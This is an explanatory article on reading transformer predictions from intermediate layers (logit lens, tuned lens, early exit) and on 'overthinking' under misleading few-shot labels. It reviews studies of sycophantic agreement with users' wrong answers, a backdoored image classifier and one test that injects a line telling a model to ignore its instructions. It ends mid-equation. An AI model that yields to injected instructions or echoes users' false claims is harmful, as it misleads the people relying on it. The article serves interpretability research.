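# Intermediate-layer and final-layer predictions in transformers: which are more robust, and which show what the model decides

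## How a transformer builds a prediction and how it can be read early

A transformer is the type of neural network behind ChatGPT, Claude and most other current language models. It takes in text and gives a probability to every possible next piece of text. The computation passes through a stack of layers (GPT-3, from 2020, had 96), and users see only the last layer's output. Researchers can also convert the model's internal state partway up the stack into a prediction. This early prediction sometimes differs from the final one, and it can be more accurate. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, found that when the worked examples in a prompt have wrong labels, middle layers often give more accurate answers than the whole model.

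We need to know what an early prediction measures before we can tell whether the evidence supports the claim that the model computed the right answer and then discarded it. Working this out takes a little arithmetic.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up a vector for each token in the prompt, called the token's embedding. This vector contains several hundred numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a very large one. Each layer then changes the vector. A token's hidden state at layer $\ell$, written $h_\ell$, is its vector after that layer, with $h_0$ for the embedding and $h_L$ for the state after the last layer. The model predicts the next token from the hidden state of the last token in the prompt.

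Each layer contains attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention heads carry information from one token to another. A head computes a "query" vector for the current token, and a "key" and a "value" vector for that token and each one before it. It takes the dot product of the query with every key and converts the results into positive weights that sum to one. It then takes the weighted sum of the value vectors and multiplies it by an output matrix. If a prompt lists film reviews with their labels, a head whose weights fall mostly on the earlier labels will carry information about them to the position where the model has to predict a new label.

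The MLP handles each token separately, so anything it uses from the rest of the prompt has to arrive through the attention heads. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix, typically expanding it to about four times its size, applies a simple nonlinear function, and then multiplies by a second matrix to return the vector to its original size. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, describes MLPs as often transforming features and retrieving facts.

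What makes early reading possible is the way these outputs combine. Heads and MLPs do not replace the hidden state; they add to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum the residual stream. They think of it as a communication channel, since it does no processing itself and every layer takes its input from it. If $a_k$ is the combined output of the attention heads in layer $k$, and $m_k$ the output of its MLP, then

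$$h_k = h_{k-1} + a_k + m_k .$$

Applying this rule over and over from layer $\ell$ to the top gives

$$h_L = h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} (a_k + m_k).$$

So the final hidden state exactly equals the state at any earlier layer plus everything that later layers add. The terms are not independent, though, because each $a_k$ and $m_k$ depends on the stream just before it is added, and each $a_k$ also depends on the hidden states of other tokens.

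One step remains. The unembedding, a matrix $W_U$ with one row per vocabulary token, turns the final hidden state into a score for each token, after a normalisation step has rescaled the vector:

$$\text{scores} = W_U \, \mathrm{Norm}(h_L).$$

Researchers call these scores logits, and a softmax function turns them into probabilities. Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with no layers, in which the embedding goes straight to the unembedding. This model can predict the next token only from the present one. It can learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack", but nothing that depends on an earlier word. In a real model, the layers have to add whatever else the prediction takes from the prompt.

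Some recent models do not simply add each layer's output to a single residual stream. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, studied a design called manifold-constrained hyper-connections, which keeps several residual streams side by side and mixes them at every layer with learned matrices. Later layers in such a model therefore rearrange what was already there as well as adding to it. Peng and colleagues point out that most interpretability techniques assume a single stream and do not carry over directly. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a series of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes the design's use in those models. The models that Halawi and colleagues tested, such as GPT-J and Llama 2, have the ordinary single stream.

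### The logit lens and the tuned lens

Take the equation for $h_L$ and set every later update to zero. What remains is $h_\ell$, and the model's own normalisation and unembedding will accept it as they would accept $h_L$:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = W_U \, \mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell).$$

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced this method, the logit lens, in a 2020 post about GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. According to the summary in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023), the post found that the distributions read from successive layers of GPT-2 converge fairly steadily on the final answer. The method needs no training and uses one matrix multiplication per layer. *U-Space* (2026), a paper on where uncertainty arises in language models, describes it as approximating the layers between the one being read and the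 output as the identity, as if they left their input unchanged.

The unembedding can give sensible predictions from a middle layer's hidden state mainly because the layers add to a shared vector. Such layers have some tendency to keep using the same coordinates, so a direction that raises the score of "cat" at the final layer may well do so in earlier layers. But standard training doesn't enforce this, because it grades only the prediction made from $h_L$. The unembedding can therefore produce nonsense from a middle layer's hidden state without any penalty in training, and in several models that is roughly what happens.

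Zero is also an odd choice of replacement. Suppose the later layers add much the same vector whatever the prompt is. The unembedding has then come to rely on that vector's presence, and the logit lens takes it away. Belrose and colleagues therefore add a learned constant $b_\ell$ in place of the missing updates. They also multiply the hidden state by a learned matrix $A_\ell$, to correct for the way that the model's coordinates drift from layer to layer. The result is the tuned lens:

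$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell).$$

Each layer gets its own $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$, and the model itself stays frozen. Training starts from $A_\ell$ equal to the identity and $b_\ell$ equal to zero, in other words from the logit lens, and adjusts both to minimise the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's final distribution $p$ and the distribution $q_\ell$ read at layer $\ell$:

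$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q_\ell) = \sum_{v} p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q_\ell(v)},$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as $q_\ell$ gives too little probability to tokens that $p$ favours. Keeping the model's own unembedding saves a good deal. With a hidden state of $d$ numbers, $A_\ell$ has $d \times d$ entries, while a fresh unembedding for each layer would need a row for every token in the vocabulary, from about 50,000 in GPT-2 to more than 250,000 in BLOOM, an open multilingual model.

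The tuned lens is trained only to match the model's final output, whether or not that output is correct. Belrose and colleagues chose this target to avoid rewarding the lens for learning things that the model itself has not. This makes the lens somewhat awkward for finding better answers in the middle layers, because a lens that met its training goal perfectly would reproduce the final answer at every layer, mistakes included. The differences it does show between layers come from the parts of the final output that an affine map (a matrix plus a constant) cannot predict from $h_\ell$.

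*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces a newer method, the Jacobian lens, which replaces the later layers with their average linear effect on present and future outputs.

### A worked example

In this example, a 28-layer model has to label film reviews as positive or negative. The prompt contains several labelled reviews, all with the labels swapped, followed by a new review that is plainly negative. The numbers that follow are invented and don't account for normalisation.

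With only two labels in play, what matters is the difference between their scores. Let $w$ be the unembedding row for "negative" minus the row for "positive". The lead of the correct label at layer $\ell$ is then the dot product $w \cdot h_\ell$, and because the residual stream is a sum, the final lead splits into parts:

$$w \cdot h_{28} = w \cdot h_{16} + \sum_{k=17}^{28} w \cdot m_k + \sum_{k=17}^{28} w \cdot a_k .$$

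Suppose the correct label leads by 1.2 at layer 16, the MLPs above that layer add 0.3 to the lead, and the attention heads above it subtract 2.5. The final lead is $1.2 + 0.3 - 2.5 = -1.0$, so the model wrongly answers "positive". If we compare only the two labels, the probability of the correct one falls from about 77% at layer 16 to about 27% at the end. We can divide the 2.5 further, because the output of an attention layer is the sum of its heads' contributions.

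The readout layer is the layer from which someone takes a prediction. In this example, a logit lens at readout layer 16 gives the right answer, and a readout at layer 28, which is the normal use of the model, gives the wrong one. The decision layer is the layer after which the final answer no longer changes, under some stated test. Suppose the correct label's lead is 0.4 at layer 19, falls to −0.2 at layer 21 and stays below zero from there on. If the test is "which label leads under the logit lens", the decision layer is 21. Layer 12 is not the decision layer, even if the correct label first took the lead there, because the answer changed later. Finding the decision layer this way requires readings from all the layers above it, since the answer could still change at any of them.

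Subtracting the late heads' contribution gives the correct label a lead of 1.5, but deleting the heads from the model might give a different result. The late MLPs computed their 0.3 from a stream that the heads had already changed, and without the heads they might have added 2 or subtracted 2. The only way to find out is to run the model again with the heads removed.

For a given hidden state, normalisation multiplies every term in the sum by the same positive factor (and in some models adds a constant), so the sum can still be split into contributions. But the factor varies from layer to layer, so a lead of 1.2 at layer 16 is not quite the same quantity as a lead of 1.2 at layer 28.

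The heads' 2.5 came from the hidden states of other tokens, where the swapped labels are. A reading of the last token at layer 16 leaves out any information that has not yet moved there from those positions. The reading can therefore look unaffected by the false examples because their influence has not yet reached the last token.

### Early exit and "overthinking"

Engineers used intermediate predictions to save computation before the logit lens existed. If the prediction is already good enough at layer 10, the model can output it and skip the remaining layers. This is called early exit. *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (Schuster, Fisch and colleagues, 2022) applied it to text generation. After each layer, the system computes a confidence score, such as the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens. If the score passes a threshold, the system outputs the top token;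 otherwise it continues to the next layer. This made generation up to three times as fast on summarisation, translation and question answering.

They also measured the potential gain from exiting at the first layer whose top token matches the final one, a rule that no real system could use. With this rule, an eight-layer model summarising news articles needed an average of 1.53 layers per token. Its summaries scored 38.24 on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with a reference summary, against 38.32 for the full model. The final answer was therefore available very early for most of the text, though we can learn little about hard tokens from the average because much of any summary consists of easy ones.

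Exiting a model early is a bigger intervention than reading its intermediate predictions. If the model stops at layer 10 for one token, later tokens have no hidden states above layer 10 to draw on for that token, so Schuster and colleagues copy the last available state to the layers above. They also train the model with a loss at every layer, which makes its intermediate states suitable for making predictions. Halawi and colleagues interpret the logit lens as a form of early exit, but they use it to study a model that was not trained for early exit.

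The word "overthinking" comes from work on images. In *Shallow-Deep Networks*, Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018) attached six small classifiers to the inner layers of standard image-recognition networks. They say a network overthinks an image when an inner classifier already has the right label before the final layer. (An earlier paper had used the word for a property of a whole network.) Often this only wastes computation. They call it destructive when the final answer is wrong, and they found that pattern in up to half of a network's errors. One network labelled 59% of test images correctly, but at least one of its seven predictions was correct for 75% of them. The 75% is a ceiling rather than an achievable accuracy, because picking the right prediction out of seven requires knowing the answer.

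In their most suggestive case, Kaya and colleagues tested a network with a backdoor, a hidden flaw deliberately planted during training that makes it label any image with a small white square in the corner as a dog. On images with the square, the fourth inner classifier was still right 87% of the time, the fifth 76%, the sixth 38%, and the final layer 12%. The misleading input reduced accuracy mainly in the later layers, which is close to what Halawi and colleagues later reported for language models when they borrowed the term "overthinking". The methods differ, though, because Kaya and colleagues trained their inner classifiers on labelled images, whereas the logit lens needs no training. In work on language models, "overthinking" now means a fall in accuracy between an intermediate layer and the last.

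Since the arrival of reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, "overthinking" and "early exit" usually refer to the length of that writing rather than to layers. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, uses "overthinking" for verbose and redundant reasoning that can lower performance. In *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026), "early exit" means cutting the written reasoning short. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) reports that 41–52% of reasoning tokens come after the model has first reached its final answer. This finding concerns the length of the text, though it could be mistaken for one about layers. Every token in that text has gone through the model's layers.

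### Three questions about one reading

Someone who reads a prediction from an intermediate layer might be asking what can be read from the hidden state there, what the model will answer, or what is true. In the film-review example, the layer 16 reading is "negative", the model's final answer is "positive", and the correct answer is "negative". On a hard question that needs the late layers, the early reading may instead be wrong and the final answer right. If the model never learned the relevant fact, both may give the same wrong answer.

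What can be read from a hidden state depends partly on the tool. A probe, which is a classifier trained on hidden states to predict a label the researcher chooses, may extract the correct label from a state where the logit lens finds nothing. Even so, the model may not use that label. Barez and colleagues warn that a hidden state can contain information that no later computation accesses, such as leftovers from earlier processing. This matters for Halawi and colleagues' initial conjecture that a model given a harmful context knows the right answer but imitates the wrong one. We would expect a correct reading at layer 16 if the conjecture were true, but also if the label were in the residual stream and had no effect on the output.

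People build and grade these tools differently depending on which of the other two questions they want to answer. A tuned lens is trained to predict the model's answer, while a probe trained on correct labels learns to predict the true one. Schuster and colleagues offer two guarantees for early exit, one that limits how far the output may differ from the full model's, and one that limits how much worse it may be than the full model's when compared with reference answers. For ordinary prompts the choice makes little difference. In the film-review example, though, an exit at layer 16 fails the first standard because it contradicts the full model, but passes the second because it is right.

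A readout layer is robust if its accuracy, measured against the true answers, falls little when the prompt is misleading. Suppose one layer scores 70% with correct examples in the prompt and 45% with false ones, and another scores 60% and 55%. The second layer is more robust, but the first is the better choice when the prompts can be trusted. A robustness figure means little without the accuracy on correct prompts, because a layer whose predictions are random loses no accuracy to false examples.

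## Readings layer by layer when the prompt contains false examples

Halawi and colleagues (2023, presented at ICLR 2024) gave language models a prompt of worked examples with either right or wrong labels, asked them to label one more text, and used the logit lens to read the answer at every layer. If false examples reduce accuracy only in the later layers, the readings from the two kinds of prompt should agree up to some layer and differ after it.

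They tested eleven models. Eight had only been pretrained on text: GPT2-XL, GPT-J, GPT-NeoX-20B, Llama-2-7B and four sizes of Pythia, a family of open models built for research. The other three were versions of GPT2-XL, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX with extra training in following instructions. The texts came from 14 classification datasets on sentiment, hate speech, topic, paraphrase and whether one sentence follows from another. A toy dataset called Unnatural asks for the category of a single word. For each model and dataset, they sampled 1,000 prompts with 0 to 40 demonstrations (0 to 20 for GPT2-XL, which can take in less text).

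### Making the labels false

Suppose a prompt in the style of Unnatural has four labelled words and then asks about "horse". The labels could look like this:

| Word | Correct | Permuted | Random | Half correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| onion | plant | sport | animal | plant |
| hockey | sport | animal | sport | animal |
| garlic | plant | sport | animal | sport |
| goat | animal | plant | sport | animal |

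Permuted labels consistently replace each category with another. Here plants are labeled as sports, sports as animals and animals as plants, so a model that learns the rule will answer "plant" for "horse". Halawi and colleagues drew a new permutation for each prompt. Random labels follow no rule, and a half-correct prompt mixes true labels with permuted ones.

All three kinds of false label lowered the accuracy of the final output. With 40 demonstrations, GPT-J's accuracy was 0.28 lower with permuted labels than with correct ones, 0.15 lower with random labels and 0.12 lower with half-correct labels. The last two figures may be so close because about half of random labels are correct by chance in a two-class task. As the share of false labels rose from 20% to 80%, accuracy changed smoothly between the two extremes.

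As demonstrations were added, GPT-J's errors increasingly matched the false labels in the prompt. On the nine datasets with more than two classes, where several wrong answers are possible, it predicted the specific wrong label assigned by the permutation about twice as often with 40 demonstrations as with none.

These scores are calibrated accuracies, which correct for the fact that models often favour one label whatever the input. Suppose a layer gives "positive" a probability between 0.6 and 0.9 for every film review. Under ordinary accuracy, it predicts "positive" every time and is right half the time. In a two-class task, Halawi and colleagues instead count a reading as correct if the probability of the true label is above that label's median over the whole dataset. If the median for "positive" is 0.75, the layer scores well when most positive reviews are above 0.75 and most negative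 ones are below it. With $k$ classes, the threshold is the $\frac{k-1}{k}$ quantile, so that random guessing scores $1/k$.

Calibrated accuracy therefore measures whether a layer ranks the inputs correctly, not how often a user would see the right answer if the model stopped there. The researchers also plotted GPT-J's ordinary accuracy, which was much noisier in the early layers and sometimes no better than guessing. They still found overthinking on a majority of the datasets.

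### Where the readings separate

Under correct demonstrations, accuracy tended to rise with depth. Under permuted or random labels, it was similar in the early layers, then diverged and fell. Halawi and colleagues call the layers where this divergence happens the critical layers, and for a given model they were at about the same depth on almost every dataset. They are identified by the first layer at which the accuracy gap between the two kinds of prompt reaches half its final size. For GPT-J, this falls between layers 13 and 14 (of 28) on all but two datasets. Halawi and colleagues report layer 9 for Pythia-6.9B, layers 13 to 17 for Llama-2-7B and layers 10 to 13 for the instruction-tuned GPT-NeoX.

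The table shows the average accuracies reported for three models, in per cent, at one chosen intermediate layer and at the final layer. The last column is the difference between the two, which is the loss our definition of robustness depends on.

| Model | Readout layer | Correct labels | Permuted labels | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 16 | 64.0 | 47.7 | 16.3 |
| GPT-J | 28 (final) | 65.5 | 37.4 | 28.1 |
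| GPT2-XL | 30 | 53.7 | 44.6 | 9.1 |
| GPT2-XL | 48 (final) | 54.2 | 42.0 | 12.2 |
| GPT-NeoX | 32 | 62.2 | 46.1 | 16.1 |
| GPT-NeoX | 44 (final) | 61.7 | 45.2 | 16.5 |

Random guessing would average about 37% over the 14 datasets, since six of them have two classes and the others have between three and fourteen. So with permuted labels, the full GPT-J did no better on average than guessing, while its layer 16 did about ten points better. With correct labels, layer 16 scored only 1.5 points below the full model.

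Layer 16 still lost 16 points to the false labels, more than half of what the full model lost. We should expect this, because layer 16 comes after GPT-J's critical layers, and by definition half of the gap has opened by then. An exit before the critical layers would avoid more of the damage, but it would also come before much of the computation that makes the model's answers good.

GPT-J is also the most favourable case of the three models. With false labels, reading from the earlier layer raised GPT2-XL's accuracy by 2.7 points and GPT-NeoX's by 0.9, and each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points. I see no evidence in these figures that reading GPT-NeoX at layer 32 adds robustness, and that layer may be too late.

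For each of all eleven models, Halawi and colleagues chose an exit layer and counted how many of 16 datasets had better predictions at that layer than from the full model under permuted labels. The 16 datasets were the 14 real ones, Unnatural, and a variant of the film-review dataset SST-2.

| Model | Layers in model | Exit layer | Datasets won, of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 48 | 36 | 13 |
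| GPT-J | 28 | 16 | 15 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 44 | 27 | 14 |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 14 | 11 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 32 | 13 | 12 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 5 | 11 |
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 16 | 11 |
| Llama-2-7B | 32 | 19 | 16 |
| GPT2-XL, instruction-tuned | 48 | 7 | 12 |
| GPT-J, instruction-tuned | 28 | 17 | 13 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B, instruction-tuned | 44 | 32 | 11 |

The early exit won in 139 of 176 comparisons, or 79%. Size made little difference within the Pythia family, where the largest model has about thirty times as many parameters as the smallest. Halawi and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning does not affect overthinking either, though the count did fall slightly in each of the three tuned models. Llama-2-7B provides the best evidence that overthinking is not only a symptom of undertrained late layers. It was trained on far more text than any of the other models, yet its layer 19 beat the full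 model on every dataset. If undertraining were the only cause, Llama-2-7B should have shown less overthinking than GPT-J, which is about the same size.

For four of the other models, the exit layer beats the full model on exactly 11 of 16 datasets, which is weaker evidence than it looks. If the two were equally good, the exit layer would still win on at least 11 about one time in ten. The best exit layer also varies widely. It is layer 36 for GPT2-XL but layer 7 for its instruction-tuned version, which has the same architecture. These layers were picked after seeing the scores, which is also a problem for anyone who has to choose one in advance.

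An early layer can also win with random predictions. With two classes and swapped labels, a model that has learned the swap perfectly scores 0%, while an early layer that predicts at random scores 50%. The GPT-J averages are therefore more informative than the count of wins, because they show layer 16 scoring above chance.

### Did the model make a mistake or learn a new rule?

Calling permuted labels false is awkward. If a prompt labels forty good reviews in a row "negative" and never labels one "positive", a sensible reader might conclude that "negative" is the word for good reviews here. On that view, the late layers are following the prompt's labeling convention.

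To test whether the model treats permuted labels as a mere renaming, Halawi and colleagues changed the labels in SST-2 from "Positive" and "Negative" to "A" and "B". If it does, the layer-by-layer readings should look the same in both versions. Accuracy fell in the late layers in both, but it rose above chance in the intermediate layers only with the meaningful labels. The researchers take this as evidence that the true meaning of the labels matters.

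I think the result also helps explain the early readings. "A" has no connection with good reviews until the prompt makes one, so an early layer has no correct answer to find. The late fall in the A/B version must therefore come from the model learning the prompt's convention, and the same learning presumably accounts for some of the fall with ordinary labels. With ordinary labels, though, the early readings are better than chance because they depend on what the words "positive" and "negative" mean outside the prompt.

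The results for different prompt formats point the same way. The researchers ran SST-2 with fifteen wordings, and ten of them produced the rise and fall in accuracy. In all ten, the labels were "positive" and "negative" or "good" and "bad". Four formats did not produce it. One of these asked "Positive Review?" and took "Yes" or "No", another used "True" and "False", and two used star ratings of 5 and 0. (The fifteenth, with "liked" and "hated", gave poor accuracy whether the demonstrations were right or wrong.)

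One possible explanation is that by the middle layers, the model may have associated the gloomy words in a review with the word "negative", as it would in any text, without having identified the task in the prompt. To answer "No" to "Positive Review?", it has to combine the review's sentiment with the question. If this happens only in the later layers, where the false labels also take effect, then the right answer can't be read from any intermediate layer before the false examples act. This is a conjecture from one dataset, and the experiment was not designed to test it. If it is right, an accurate middle-layer reading is weaker evidence than it seems that the model had settled on the correct answer.

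### Correct demonstrations and no demonstrations

Halawi and colleagues report that exiting early, at the critical layer, also improved performance when the demonstrations were correct, on a majority of datasets for every model. They found this surprising and suggest that the pretraining goal of predicting ordinary text may not quite match the task of labelling things from a few examples.

The gain from early exit under false labels is therefore not all due to avoiding the effect of those labels. A fairer estimate of that effect subtracts whatever the same exit gains or loses under correct labels. For GPT-J, exiting at layer 16 gains 10.3 points with false labels and loses 1.5 with correct ones, so about 12 points are specific to the false labels. The same calculation gives about 3 points for GPT2-XL at layer 30 and less than half a point for GPT-NeoX at layer 32.

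Halawi and colleagues also ran the models with no demonstrations. This baseline matters in practice because someone who distrusts the examples in a prompt can delete them and still use the whole model. Early exit does not reliably beat deleting the examples. In a preliminary test on eight tasks, the researchers inserted a line telling GPT-NeoX to ignore its instructions and output "none". Exiting at layer 20 beat the full model on these prompts, but it beat the model without demonstrations only some of the time.

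Early-layer readings may also agree across prompts with correct and false examples because the logit lens gives the label words little probability at that depth. The gap in accuracy opened at about the layer where their share became substantial. The researchers trace a good part of the gap to a few late attention heads that copy labels from earlier demonstrations.

### The tuned lens on BLOOM and GPT-Neo

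The logit lens fails on some models, so the false-demonstration experiment could not include them. On BLOOM, for example, Belrose and colleagues found that the lens's top prediction was often the input token in more than half of the layers. They repeated the experiment with the tuned lens on BLOOM 560M and on GPT-Neo at 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters. Their plots show results for SICK, a dataset of sentence pairs with three labels, where guessing gives an accuracy of about 0.33. Under false demonstrations, accuracy in all three models peaked at 0.40 to 0.45 in an early layer and fell to the level of guessing at the last layer.

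The replication is not fully independent, because Halawi and Steinhardt co-wrote both papers. It is still useful, because a lens trained to match the final output ought to make the effect harder to find. But the lens was trained on ordinary text, not on prompts full of false labels, so it maps a middle layer to what the model would usually go on to predict. On a misleading prompt, that can differ from what the model does predict.

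The peak is only 7 to 12 points above guessing, on a task that these small models do badly. The result supports the claim that the last layer is less accurate than an earlier one, but gives much less support to the idea that the earlier layer encodes the correct answer.

### Newer models

All of these results come from models released between 2019 and 2023. The closest work to a direct replication since then is *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026), which found overthinking on eight classification tasks in a Llama-3-8B model with extra training for early exit.

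*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) reports a much sharper drop in accuracy between layers. The task was to answer "dog" or "cat" to short descriptions such as "barks, fetches sticks". All eight demonstrations had the same label, which was the wrong answer for the test item. In Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, logit-lens accuracy was about 100% at layers 9 to 11 and 0% by layer 14. Liu concludes that the model computes the correct answer and then overwrites it.

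The comparison prompts make me doubt this. With balanced and correct labels, the readings were also about 100% at layers 9 to 11 and then fell to 49%, so false labels cannot explain that fall. Liu scores only the items whose right answer is "dog", so a layer that favoured "dog" for every input would get a perfect score. Liu argues that any bias in the lens cancels out because it affects both kinds of prompt equally. That is a fair defence of the difference that appears after layer 11, but not of the claim that the right answer was present at layer 9, since a constant bias towards "dog" would produce the same 100% under both prompts. Calibrated accuracy, or a score over both classes, would have avoided this problem.

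### A user's wrong opinion in place of false labels

In other recent work, the user states a wrong answer in the prompt and the model may go along with it, which researchers call sycophancy. These prompts are closer to how people use chatbots than forty mislabelled reviews are.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, gave seven models multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark of academic subjects, along with a user opinion such as "I believe the right answer is B". The opinion was always wrong, and the models agreed with it 63.7% of the time on average. The researchers then took logit-lens readings from two of the models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In the Llama model, neither the right answer nor the user's answer had a clear lead in the first ten layers. Around layers 16 to 19, the readings with and without the opinion diverged, much as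 they do at a critical layer. But when the prompt contained the opinion, the readings never strongly favored the correct answer at any layer, so they don't show later layers overriding a correct answer, despite the paper's title.

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, found the same in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on science questions from MMLU. They compared the probabilities of the four answer letters at each layer. All four stayed near 25% until layer 16, after which the probability of the user's wrong answer rose. They analysed only questions that the model answered correctly without the user's opinion and wrongly with it. We would most expect a correct answer to appear and then vanish on these questions, but it did not appear.

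Their results also show that we can infer little from readings that agree. When they replaced the last token's hidden state with the one from the same question without the opinion, the final answer began to recover once the replacement was made at about layer 12. The opinion was therefore already affecting the hidden state at layers where the logit lens showed the four answer letters as equally likely.

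The difference from the sentiment results may be due to the answer letters. Without any opinion in the prompt, the correct letter also stayed near 25% until layer 16. A model can't pick "D" until it has connected the letter with the option beside it, just as it can't use "A" correctly in the relabelled SST-2 task until it has learned what "A" stands for. It can answer "negative" without this step. If this is the reason, the early correct reading might return in a sycophancy test with answers in words, but neither group took layer-by-layer readings on such a test.

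Only one of these experiments includes a much larger model. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, took logit-lens readings from Gemma-2-2B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-70B on prompts where a user claims something true or false. At each layer, Pandey measured the average difference in readings between trials where the model gave in to a false claim and trials where it resisted. In Gemma, the difference peaked at layer 19 of 26, at more than twice its final size. In Mistral, it peaked at 89% above its final size, though only at layer 30 of 32. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama, it grew until the last layer. Pandey interprets this as a late override that is distinct in small models and spread across many layers in large ones.

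I would put less weight on this than Pandey does. A peak before the final layer shows that the two groups of trials differ most at that layer. "Overthinking" requires that the correct answer was ahead there in the trials where the model gave in, which the peak doesn't show. So the results don't clearly replicate the pattern in the smaller models or refute it in the largest. The largest model's result does remove one reason for assuming that findings from GPT-J carry over to models ten times its size.

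### Beyond classification

A result from speech recognition suggests that earlier layers can also work better than the final layer on other kinds of difficult input. Whisper is an OpenAI model in which an encoder processes the sound and a decoder writes the text. In *Languages in Whisper-Style Speech Encoders Align Both Phonetically and Semantically*, Shim, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2025) fed the decoder the output of one of the last few encoder layers instead of the final one, on seven languages with little or no support in Whisper. They chose the layer for each language using separate development data. Character and word error rates both fell for five of the seven languages.

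For Javanese, reading the output from layer 29 of 32 instead of the final layer cut the character error rate from 41.3% to 36.1%. The final layer tended to turn Javanese speech into Indonesian words, while the earlier layer stayed closer to the sounds. For Kyrgyz the rate fell further, from 138% to 100.5%, but the transcripts were still useless (the rate can pass 100% because the model adds characters that nobody said). The disturbance in this experiment is an unfamiliar language rather than a misleading prompt, but the result resembles overthinking because the last layers pull the output towards something more familiar and away from the input.

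None of the studies here measures accuracy by layer under false demonstrations in models with more than 20 billion parameters, in reasoning models, or for answers longer than a label. A false example could lead a reasoning model to write mistaken steps, and even its early layers would then be processing those steps when it answers. The newest models with layer-by-layer readings under false demonstrations date from 2024. Liu also tested newer Qwen models, but only on their final answers. Most companies do not release the weights of their strongest models, so only they can run the experiment on those models.

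## Removing late layers and attention heads

A reading can show that the correct label leads at layer 16 and trails at the final layer, but not which later component reversed the order. Researchers look for that component by ablation. They remove a component's contribution, usually by setting its output to zero, and run the model again. If accuracy recovers with false demonstrations and stays about the same with correct ones, the component was probably passing on the false labels.

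### Late heads and late MLPs

Halawi and colleagues zeroed either all the attention heads or all the MLPs after a chosen layer (layer 16 of 28 in GPT-J, 30 of 48 in GPT2-XL and 32 of 44 in GPT-NeoX). They also zeroed both together, which is the same as applying a logit lens at the chosen layer, so those figures repeat the early readings already given. The last two columns of the table contain the new evidence. The table shows average calibrated accuracy over the 14 datasets in per cent, with a standard error of about 1.5 points for each figure.

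| Model | Labels in prompt | Full model | Without late layers | Without late heads | Without late MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | Permuted | 37.4 | 47.7 | 47.6 | 38.0 |
| GPT-J | Correct | 65.5 | 64.0 | 64.5 | 65.8 |
| GPT2-XL | Permuted | 42.0 | 44.6 | 46.1 | 42.9 |
| GPT2-XL | Correct | 54.2 | 53.7 | 54.1 | 52.5 |
| GPT-NeoX | Permuted | 45.2 | 46.1 | 44.4 | 44.8 |
| GPT-NeoX | Correct | 61.7 | 62.2 | 60.9 | 56.8 |

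In GPT-J, removing the late attention heads raises accuracy under permuted labels by about ten points, as much as removing the late layers entirely. Removing the late MLPs raises it by less than one point. Accuracy under correct labels barely changes, so the ablation hasn't broken the model. GPT2-XL shows the same pattern with a smaller gain of about four points.

Removing the late heads did not help GPT-NeoX. This is weak evidence against the explanation, because exiting GPT-NeoX at layer 32 gained only 0.9 points, so there was almost no overthinking that the heads could have caused. But the evidence that late heads cause overthinking therefore comes from just two models, and mostly from one of them.

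GPT-NeoX also shows why we need both accuracies, not just the gap between them. Removing its late MLPs lowered accuracy under correct labels by 4.9 points and did not raise accuracy under permuted labels. The gap shrank from 16.5 points to 12.0 because the model got worse with correct labels, not because it became more robust. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) reports a similar problem. Removing most attention heads appeared to improve the models' learning from context, because the damage to ordinary prediction left more tokens that context could help predict.

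### False induction heads

Elhage and colleagues first described induction heads in 2021. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. If "Obama" followed "Barack" earlier in a text, the head raises the score of "Obama" the next time "Barack" appears.

Halawi and colleagues looked for heads that do something similar with classes of input instead of identical tokens. They define a false induction head by three properties:

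- It is label-attending: its attention falls mostly on the labels of earlier demonstrations.
- It is class-sensitive: among those labels, it prefers the ones that follow inputs of the same class as the new input.
- It is label-promoting: it raises the score of the labels it attends to.

Suppose a prompt labels tomato, garlic and kale as "sport" and then asks about beet. A head with all three properties attends to the "sport" labels and makes the model more likely to answer "sport".

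The prefix-matching score combines the first two properties. For a head $h$, a new input $x$ and demonstrations $(x_i, y_i)$, let $\mathrm{Att}^h(x, y_i)$ be the attention that the head pays to label $y_i$ when the model is about to answer. Then

$$\mathrm{PM}^h = \sum_{i:\,\mathrm{class}(x_i)=\mathrm{class}(x)} \mathrm{Att}^h(x,y_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i:\,\mathrm{class}(x_i)\neq\mathrm{class}(x)} \mathrm{Att}^h(x,y_i),$$

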